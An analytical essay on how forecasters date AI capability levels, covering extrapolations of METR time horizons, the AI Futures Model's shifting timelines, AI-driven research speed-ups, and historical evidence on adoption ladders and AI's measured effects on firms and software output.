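A share of work is better material, because going from 10 to 20 percent adds as much work as going from 20 to 30. Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, has therefore tempted people to extend it. If we take the February figure as exactly 1 percent, three common curves pass through both points:

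| Curve | AI leads 50% | AI leads 90% | AI leads 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | October 2026 | early 2027 | never quite |
| Exponential | September 2026 | October 2026 | end of October 2026 |

The straight line, the exponential and the logistic curve all fit perfectly, because each has two adjustable numbers and there are only two data points. The exponential is the least believable near the top, because its growth doesn't slow as the share approaches 100 percent. The logistic curve is the usual choice for a share that starts near zero and ends near 100 percent, but it is very sensitive to the starting figure. If the true share in February was 0.1 percent, the logistic curve reaches 90 percent about two months sooner, while the straight line hardly changes.

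None of these curves gives a date for full autonomy, because in August no work had reached AL5, the fully autonomous level, and a curve fitted only to zeros stays at zero. Even if AI led every task, a person would still supervise each one and approve the output.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's graph of automation levels over time to forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive in late 2027. SAR is the level at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Any such date depends on a judgment about how much of the work must reach which automation level to count as a SAR.

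### Anchoring a level to a measure

The sounder method is to pick a continuous measure, decide what value of it corresponds to the level, and extend the measure's trend to that value. The chosen value is called the anchor. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

$$\text{arrival date} = \text{today} + \text{doubling time}\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{anchor}}{\text{current value}}\right)$$

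The most popular measure for this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table starts from 27 hours in late November 2026 and shows when the time horizon would reach several possible anchors if it doubled every 3.6 months or at the older rate of every seven months, counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

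| Anchor | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 work month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 1 work year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 3 work years | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 100 work years | September 2030 | May 2034 |

A level such as "can replace a company's programmers" could plausibly belong in any of these rows. The choice of row moves the date by three years even at the faster rate, and no measurement of today's models can show which row is correct.

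Errors in the current value matter less, because the formula takes a logarithm. Even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible shifts the forecast date by just over four months at the faster rate. Counting people's failed attempts, which raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent in the same reanalysis, shifts it by one to two months. An error in the slope is more serious, because its effect grows with every doubling. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility the reanalysis could not test. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and so change the estimated doubling time.

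Changing the tasks can also change the slope of the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a January update that increased the task set from 170 to 228 and doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more. Estimates for old models fell, by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, shortening the doubling time from 165 days to 131. The forecast date for a level ten doublings away would therefore be about 11 months earlier, without any new model. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

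The same problem makes it hard to judge Cotra's claim in March that a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to that median, but it used a harder set of tasks, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The time horizon also may not measure the kind of work the level describes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI is used inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is 18 months of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October, which means the delay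 is getting longer and a fixed 18-month correction would not be enough.

Even on METR's own tasks, increasing the task length by the same factor need not take the same amount of time, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed. Fithian found that the relationship is closer to a straight line above 30 minutes. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone extrapolating from 27 hours, but there are very few tasks of that length to check it on.

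### The AI Futures Model

The most developed attempt to date a whole ladder comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has these main levels:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. This is Cotra's parity, applied to coding.
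- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI can take over all of the company's AI research, as defined above.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

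Percentiles can't measure ability above the top of the human range, so the definition of ASI takes a distance within that range and extends it past the top. This requires a scale on which distances are meaningful. AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

The model doesn't simply extend a line to a date. It works in four steps:

1. It projects how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have. Both grow more slowly in later years, as chips, money and recruits become harder to find.
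2. It calculates how fast these resources improve the company's software, allowing for the fact that improvements get harder to find. Multiplying training compute by software efficiency gives "effective compute", the model's measure of overall progress.
3. It extends METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute until it reaches the anchor for AC.
4. It adds the work of the AIs themselves to the resources in step 2, so that better AI produces faster progress.

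The forecasters repeat this process many times with different settings and get a probability distribution over dates for each level. Data supports some of the settings, and the others are intuitive guesses.

The shape of the trend in step 3 is one of the most important guesses. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The forecasters therefore prefer a curve on which each doubling takes less effective compute than the last. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, assumed ordinary exponential growth and kept his other settings unchanged, this delayed his forecast for AC by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

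Step 4 creates a feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes how more capable AI provides more research labor, which increases total research effort, which makes AI more capable. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how long each doubling of AI's contribution takes compared with the one before. If each takes 0.7 times as long, ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first, but if each takes 1.2 times as long, they take 26 times as long as the first.

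The AI Futures Project's model for *AI 2027* used a ratio of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median ratio was 1.2, counting only improvements in AI's research "taste", such as its choice of experiments. But 38 percent of the simulations had a ratio below 1, so the model allowed for either explosive progress or slow progress over a long period. More computing power would speed up progress in either case.

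### Why the forecasts moved

The project has published its forecasts regularly, so readers can see why the dates change. The next table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, which reflect their own overall views after adjusting the model's results.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI in 2028 | TED-AI in 2031 | |
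| January 2026 | AC in late 2029, TED-AI in December 2030 | AC in early 2032, TED-AI in January 2035 | a new model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | faster time-horizon growth, and for Kokotajlo a lower anchor |
| August 2026 | SAR around the end of 2028 | little change | new anchors |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The forecasts for TED-AI come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a reply to newspapers that had reported a dramatic delay. Some had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast has not changed.

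There was a real delay too, and most of it came from the forecasters' desks. With Lifland's settings, the model's date for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stricter level than AC, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
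| Less help from AI before coding is automated | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor | 1 year later |

Most of the change in the date came from correcting the old model rather than from new evidence about AI. Only about 0.6 of the first year came from observing that time horizons at 80 percent success had grown more slowly than expected. The largest correction involved two mistakes. One was the assumption that software improvements never get harder to find, which meant that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast forever. The other was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to the superhuman coder.

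In April 2026 the forecasts moved back. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list four main reasons:

1. They switched to METR's new task set.
2. They added results for three new models.
3. They revised the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
4. Kokotajlo cut the anchor for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This anchor is a time horizon at 80 percent success.

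The first reason is a change of measuring instrument, the second is new data about AI, the third follows partly from both, and the fourth is a change of mind about what the level requires. The update doesn't break down how much each contributed to the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's AC date moved, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming simple exponential growth. Starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching three work years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the anchor to one work year then saves another 6 months. The figures would be different with the model's bending curve, but the faster doubling probably did more than the new anchor.

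Kokotajlo may have counted the same evidence twice. Opus 4.6 scored well on METR's tasks, which supported the faster trend, and he also lowered the anchor because of the model. Making both changes is legitimate if the model turned out to be more useful in practice than its time horizon suggested. But if he was impressed by the same ability that METR had already measured, that ability should have moved the date only once.

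### Uplift and revenue as anchors

By August the forecasters were dissatisfied with time horizons. Nobody knew which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend bends upward. The forecasters added two other measures and combined the results.

Their favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC:

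$$5\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right)\approx 21\text{ months}$$

This simple version puts AC in about May 2028. Its advantage is that people disagree much less about which uplift corresponds to AC than about which time horizon does. Varying the uplift from 10 to 40 changes the date by less than a year, while varying the time horizon from one month to 100 years changes it by about three years, even with METR's latest doubling time.

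The drawback is that uplift is hard to measure, and people may well overestimate how much AI helps them. In surveys, Anthropic employees' estimates of uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters adjusted this rate to account for an unusually strong model and the judgment of researchers they trust.

The third measure is the leading AI company's revenue. It had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extended this relationship to estimate revenue at AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The revenue a company would have when it could first do without programmers is also unknown.

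Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. This is mildly encouraging because the measures are different. But one person chose the anchors and growth rates for all of them, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

The August update also made clear that the dates assume AI developers go as fast as they technically can. If a government or company slowed AI development, that would not prove such a forecast wrong, so this assumption belongs next to the date.

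### The surprise in November

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74. Applying the same calculation to METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3, gives 1.2 to 2.4.

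Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Progress had seemed slower than in *AI 2027*, at roughly 65 percent and later 75 percent of the scenario's pace according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), but the new estimate was five months ahead of the scenario.

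Lifland and colleagues then forecast SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
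| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's assessment or on information from Anthropic, so one mistake could affect several of them, and their agreement is less impressive than it first looks. The procedure behind the earliest date is also strange. It keeps only the simulations that match the new estimate, which means discarding more than 96 percent of them and relying on the few that the forecasters had considered least likely. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because the speed-up then had to be growing less steeply.

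A forecaster whose model is this surprised should suspect both the model and the measurement. Say that the chance of so large a speed-up was 4 percent beforehand, and that METR would report about a doubling 80 percent of the time if the speed-up were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real is then

$$\frac{0.04\times0.8}{0.04\times0.8+0.96\times0.1}=0.25$$

These error rates are invented, and someone who trusts METR more will get a much higher figure. Someone who had already heard similar things from researchers at the companies shouldn't start from 4 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that people should have made many of these updates months earlier.

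Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and points out that small differences in acceleration can shift dates dramatically. For example, a level that is 24 months away at the old pace would take 20 months with a steady speed-up of 1.2, 14 with 1.7, and 10 with 2.4. If the speed-up starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, the level would also take about 10 months. All of these scenarios fit within the uncertainty of METR's estimate and what people believe about the feedback loop.

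Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which requires a quick step up from SAR. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, not whether a brilliant AI researcher soon leads to an AI that is brilliant at law or medicine, where the shortage may be of data rather than researchers. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training.

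The first objection is a good one, because a single update moved both dates even though the evidence for the lower step on the ladder was much better than the evidence for the upper one. Davidson similarly treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

### Adding up waiting times

A forecaster who doesn't trust a single model for the whole ladder may prefer to estimate the wait for each level separately and add the waits together. The forecaster can't simply add the median waits, though, because their sum is generally not the median of the total wait.

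Suppose three levels remain, and the wait for each follows a lognormal distribution with a median of one year and a spread (σ) of 1. This distribution is a common choice for times that can't be negative but can be very long. Each wait has about a two-thirds chance of lasting between 4.4 months and 2.7 years. The most likely wait is 4.4 months, but the average is about 20 months because a few waits are very long.

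If the three waits are independent, the median for all three together is close to four years. The extra year arises because a level can arrive at most one year sooner than its median but can easily be three years late, and with three levels there's a good chance that at least one is very late.

If the waits are perfectly correlated, so that a slow first level means equally slow second and third levels, the total is three times a single wait and its median is three years. Correlation also makes very short and very long totals more likely. AI has a 14 percent chance of reaching all three levels within one year if the waits are perfectly correlated, and less than 3 percent if they are independent.

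Real waits are probably correlated, since the same companies, chips and methods affect all of them. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, takeoff was at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model in 17 percent of all simulations, and in 35 percent of the simulations where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this link between an early coder and a fast takeoff was right. If coding automation takes a long time, companies will have built up huge amounts of computing power by then, and the later levels could come very quickly. A long wait for one level would then be a reason to expect a short wait for the next.

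Adding waits also gives a date that is too late if the forecaster estimates each wait as if AI started from scratch after reaching the level below. AI improves at coding and at choosing experiments at the same time. By the time it can replace the programmers, it may already have most of the research taste that a SAR needs, so the second wait could be very short.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The same trouble arises with probabilities. A skeptic can list six things that must happen before AI runs whole organizations, give each a 50 percent chance, multiply them, and conclude that the chance is under 2 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving each stage a 50 percent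 chance put Trump's overall chance at about 2 percent, but he won the nomination the following year.

Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they estimate the chance of a result by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages have gone well, which is often evidence that the next will too. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 percent. And they overlook routes to the result that skip some of the stages. The estimate depends heavily on the probability given to each stage. Six stages at 80 percent each give 26 percent, nearly 17 times as much as six at 50 percent.

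Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the correct result, however small, if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages and every stage is necessary. People who refuse to break a forecast down tend to overestimate its probability. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts, although it can't be. A vivid scenario in which AI climbs from level to level can seem too likely for the same reason.

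Both sides have a point, so it is practical to make the estimate both ways. If someone's stage-by-stage figure is 2 percent but their direct estimate is 20 percent, at least one must be wrong, and looking for the mistake usually leads to a particular stage.

Multiplying the chances of meeting each separate deadline understates the chance of reaching the top level by the final deadline, because a quick second level can make up for a slow first one. In the example with three independent waits, each level has a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year of the one before, so the chance that all three waits last a year or less is 12.5 percent. But the chance that AI reaches the top level within three years is about a third.

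### What spacecraft engineers found

Engineers have long used a ladder to judge whether a project will finish on time. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, when someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, when the technology has worked on an actual mission. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2008) compared the levels at which past space programs started with how late they finished. Programs that relied on less mature technology slipped further behind schedule on average.

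This is evidence that a ladder can help with dates, but only in a limited way. Managers had already estimated how long the work would take, and the readiness level indicated how much they had probably underestimated it. Dubos, Saleh and Braun therefore recommended that planners use curves showing the risk of various delays at each level, instead of a single completion date.

The distances between levels remain a problem even here. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, warned that readiness levels are an ordinal scale, so ordinary arithmetic on them is invalid. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 may take a few months in a laboratory, while going from 6 to 7 may require a test in space. A curve fitted to past programs can still be useful if it predicts delays well, but its slope does not measure the time needed to advance one level.

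Spacecraft planners can also consult finished projects that started from known levels, but AI forecasters can't. AI reaches a level such as AC only once, or a few times if several companies get there separately, so forecasters have no average delay to look up. In January 2026, Lifland made the adjustment by judgment, putting his own median for AC about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet.

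## How capability levels relate to adoption

Nearly all the dates in the last section were for what AI can do inside the company that built it. Most people care more about when their own work or government will change. Estimating that from a capability date requires a further assumption about how long organizations take to start using a new ability.

Sarma and colleagues separate three levels, which they call stages:

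1. **Capability existence.** An AI system has the ability for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
2. **Operational deployment.** Widely used products or workflows include the ability, but broad effects on society haven't appeared yet.
3. **Onset of societal transformation.** AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or international politics on a significant scale.

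AI researchers usually forecast the first level and economists the third. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right, if it takes 15 years to get from the first level to the third. But they may also disagree about AGI, since the economist might expect it in 2040 and think it will then spread in five years. The two dates alone don't show whether they disagree, so it helps to ask each forecaster for dates for both levels.

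Some effects skip the middle level. Sarma and colleagues note that a dangerous ability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. A model that could break into power grids would change national security even if only its developer had a copy. Expected use can also affect the economy before actual use does. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that current and expected demand for AI has sharply raised investment in data centers and pushed up the price of memory chips, while people's actual use of AI has had only small effects so far. Whether a forecaster would say AI has reached the third level therefore depends on whether they count the building boom as a transformation or count only the effects of use.

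### The lag after electrification

The usual precedent for a long delay is the electrification of American factories. Productivity across manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the factory around the flow of work instead of the shafts. Many waited to do this until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

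Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI. Companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself.

The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that people can start using AI very soon after its release, but the electrification lag was the delay between factories using electricity and seeing results. A person can open a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that wants to reorganize its wards around one still has to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and satisfy its insurers.

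Surveys from 2026 show wide use of AI but few reported effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption among American workers "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do.

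An adoption ladder could therefore place the same economy near the top or near the bottom, depending on how much use its levels require. These countries have reached a level that requires most firms to use AI for something. At least the United States has not reached one that requires most firms to use it intensively, since Carollo and colleagues find that most firms there use it lightly or not at all. These surveys also predate most of the effect of the stronger agents released in the second half of 2026.

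### Expert level without the expected effect

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark was meant to track economic effects more closely than other tests do. Hundreds of experts helped build it from realistic tasks in a wide range of jobs. As Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) recounts, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. Yet AI's economic effects remained muted in February 2026. A forecaster who expected AI to start replacing office workers once it matched experts on GDPval would have predicted the change too early.

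Epoch AI blames the way people have to build benchmarks. A test that evaluators can run quickly and often needs tidy tasks with a clear end, whereas real jobs are full of messy ones. To see how much this matters, the essay's writer gave AI three tasks from their own job:

- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model.
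- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, the writer would still rather have started again from scratch.
- ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, had to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. It copied the main text and then made up the footnotes.

The models are now old, and the writer expected AI to manage all three tasks within a few years, but didn't expect to be out of a job even then. If AI gets better at preparing questions for a podcast, for example, the staff can focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People who forecast when AI will do a job by looking at only one of its tasks will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

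Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the same thing can happen inside an AI company. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the laboratory reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that its progress had not sped up significantly. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to extra computing power and organizational investment.

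The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the next month. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he also credited self-improvement with the faster release schedule, under which Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. He did not say that the process runs without people.

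The two statements are compatible. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime. AI could also be a major source of progress without making progress faster than before, if other sources are contributing less. And a company can release models more often without improving them more quickly. The October report is better evidence for dating a speed-up because it is based on an index that Google had tracked over time, while the interview gave an executive's view of the causes, but the report doesn't cover November.

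"AI writes most of the code" would be a natural level on a ladder, just below "AI speeds up AI research". DeepMind reached the first level but did not report reaching the second. At Anthropic, where AI also leads about a quarter of the research, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main cause. So companies that use AI heavily can benefit from it to quite different degrees.

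### More code and a longer queue

Software companies keep detailed records of their work, which makes it possible to see where the gains from AI go. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare changes at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August 2026 version, coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30 percent. The number of finished pieces of work, counted when the code goes into use, rose only slightly. That rise was not statistically significant, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton found no sign that each piece of work had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain.

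The result changed in November. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff 2026) describes an updated version with data through August 2026 and a slightly different set of 655 firms. In this version, agents raised lines of code by 44 percent and finished work by 13.7 percent. Chen and Stratton call the second estimate borderline, and it is just above the limit they had set three months earlier. The change may have come from better agents, from firms learning to use them, or partly from the different sample. "More code but no more finished software" was a fair summary in October but is already somewhat out of date.

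Most of the missing output is code waiting for review. At these firms, a colleague reviews each change before it goes into use. After firms adopted agents, the time from submission to approval rose by 56 percent, and reviewers wrote 39 percent more comments per change. Firms responded by moving labor from writing code to reviewing it. Hiring would not easily solve the problem, because people who already know the code do 83 percent of the reviews. Woodruff sees the queue as a working safeguard because bug reports per developer didn't rise, but notes that the study has no data on outages.

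*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds the same pattern among individual programmers. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person from the same week a year earlier. The table gives its estimates of how much output grew among developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the programmer, and then agents that work alone.

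| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, so the findings may not apply to that software.

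Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every step combines the output of the step before with human effort. A simplified version for one step, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here *X* is the amount of incoming code, *H* is the human effort spent on it, and *Y* is the output. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling the code alone then raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, which is the most that extra code alone can add. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output.

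Forecasts that extrapolate a trend depend on what the trend measures. Suppose AI's ability to write code keeps doubling while review stays as it is. The amount of code will grow rapidly, but the amount of finished software will level off. If AI then becomes good enough for firms to trust it with review, the amount of finished software could jump without any unusual advance in writing code.

### Adoption ladders before AI

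Management researchers have been building adoption ladders for organizations since the 1970s. The best known came from Richard Nolan, who proposed in *Managing the Computer Resource* (1973) that companies pass through four stages in their use of computers. In initiation, a company buys its first computer for a few jobs such as payroll. In contagion, enthusiasm spreads and spending climbs steeply. In control, managers alarmed by the bills impose budgets and plans. In integration, the company treats computing as a normal part of the business. Nolan based the idea on the computing budgets of a few companies, which seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, and used the bends in the curve to separate the stages. By 1979 the model had six stages, with data administration and maturity at the top.

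Consultants and managers liked the model because companies could use it to see where they stood and what trouble to expect next. Two papers in the same 1984 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, then reviewed the evidence.

In *A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis*, Izak Benbasat and three colleagues reviewed studies that had tried to test the model, including several of their own. If a company is at one stage, its spending, planning, controls and users' knowledge should all be at about the same point. In the surveys they often didn't rise together, so a company could look mature by one measure and immature by another. Other researchers had looked for the S-shaped budget curve in larger samples and couldn't confirm it.

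In *Evolution and Organizational Information Systems*, John King and Kenneth Kraemer examined the logic of Nolan's model instead of collecting new data. They found that nobody had independently confirmed its main claims and argued that its structure was part of the reason. Nolan assumed that companies were heading for a known end state and described the steps toward it, but the end state kept changing because computers did. A company that had just brought its mainframe under control could return to the contagion stage when every department started buying its own small computers.

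E-government had a similar history. In *Developing Fully Functional E-government* (2001), Karen Layne and Jungwoo Lee proposed four stages for public services online:

1. **Cataloguing:** the government puts information and forms on a website.
2. **Transaction:** people can renew a license or pay a fine online.
3. **Vertical integration:** local systems connect to state and national systems that do the same job, so a license issued in one town appears in the state's records.
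4. **Horizontal integration:** systems for different services connect, so a resident can report a change of address once and every department has it.

David Coursey and Donald Norris tested this ladder and four similar ones in *Models of E-Government: Are They Correct?* (2008). They compared the models' predictions with what American local governments offered online, using three nationwide surveys from the early 2000s. Governments had put up websites quickly, as the models predicted, but then progress mostly stopped. The sites mainly gave information, a few handled transactions, and there was almost no sign of the integration at the upper levels. Coursey and Norris concluded that the models neither described nor predicted what had happened, and called them speculative.

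Layne and Lee gave no dates, so a defender could say that a few years was too short a test, and could say the same after any number of years. The lowest level was also the easiest to get right, because many governments already had websites when the ladders came out. Predictions about levels that nobody has reached yet are a fairer test of a ladder, and none of the e-government models' predictions about those levels had succeeded.

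### AI maturity models

Consultants and business schools now sell or publish similar ladders for AI, usually called maturity models. One of the better ones comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. In *Building Enterprise AI Maturity* (2024), Peter Weill, Stephanie Woerner and Ina Sebastian describe four stages: experimenting and preparing, building pilots and capabilities, developing AI ways of working, and becoming "AI future ready". They surveyed 721 companies and found that those in the two lower stages performed worse financially than their industry average, while those in the two upper stages performed better.

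That is more evidence than Nolan started with, but it doesn't show that climbing the ladder makes a company richer. A profitable company can afford more AI projects, and a well-run one will probably be better at both AI and everything else. Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, as we would expect if success comes first. A single survey also can't show whether companies reach the four stages in order, because it records each company only once.

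Researchers could follow Benbasat and colleagues and check whether a company's data, staff training, spending and use of AI reach the same level together. King and Kraemer's objection applies even more strongly to AI, which changes much faster than computers did in the 1970s. A company that reached the top of a 2024 ladder by building its own chatbots may have been poorly prepared for agents that do a day's work by themselves. The e-government results are a reason to distrust upper levels that describe an ideal few or no organizations have reached.

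Few full maturity models have been tested against later outcomes, and the closest evidence comes from studies with much simpler levels. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used Danish government records to identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and followed their employment month by month. They compared each firm with its own earlier path, which largely accounts for adopters being larger to begin with. Relative to firms that hadn't adopted AI, adopters' employment was 6 percent below its earlier path after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, and it came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The effect was too small to show up in Denmark's total employment.

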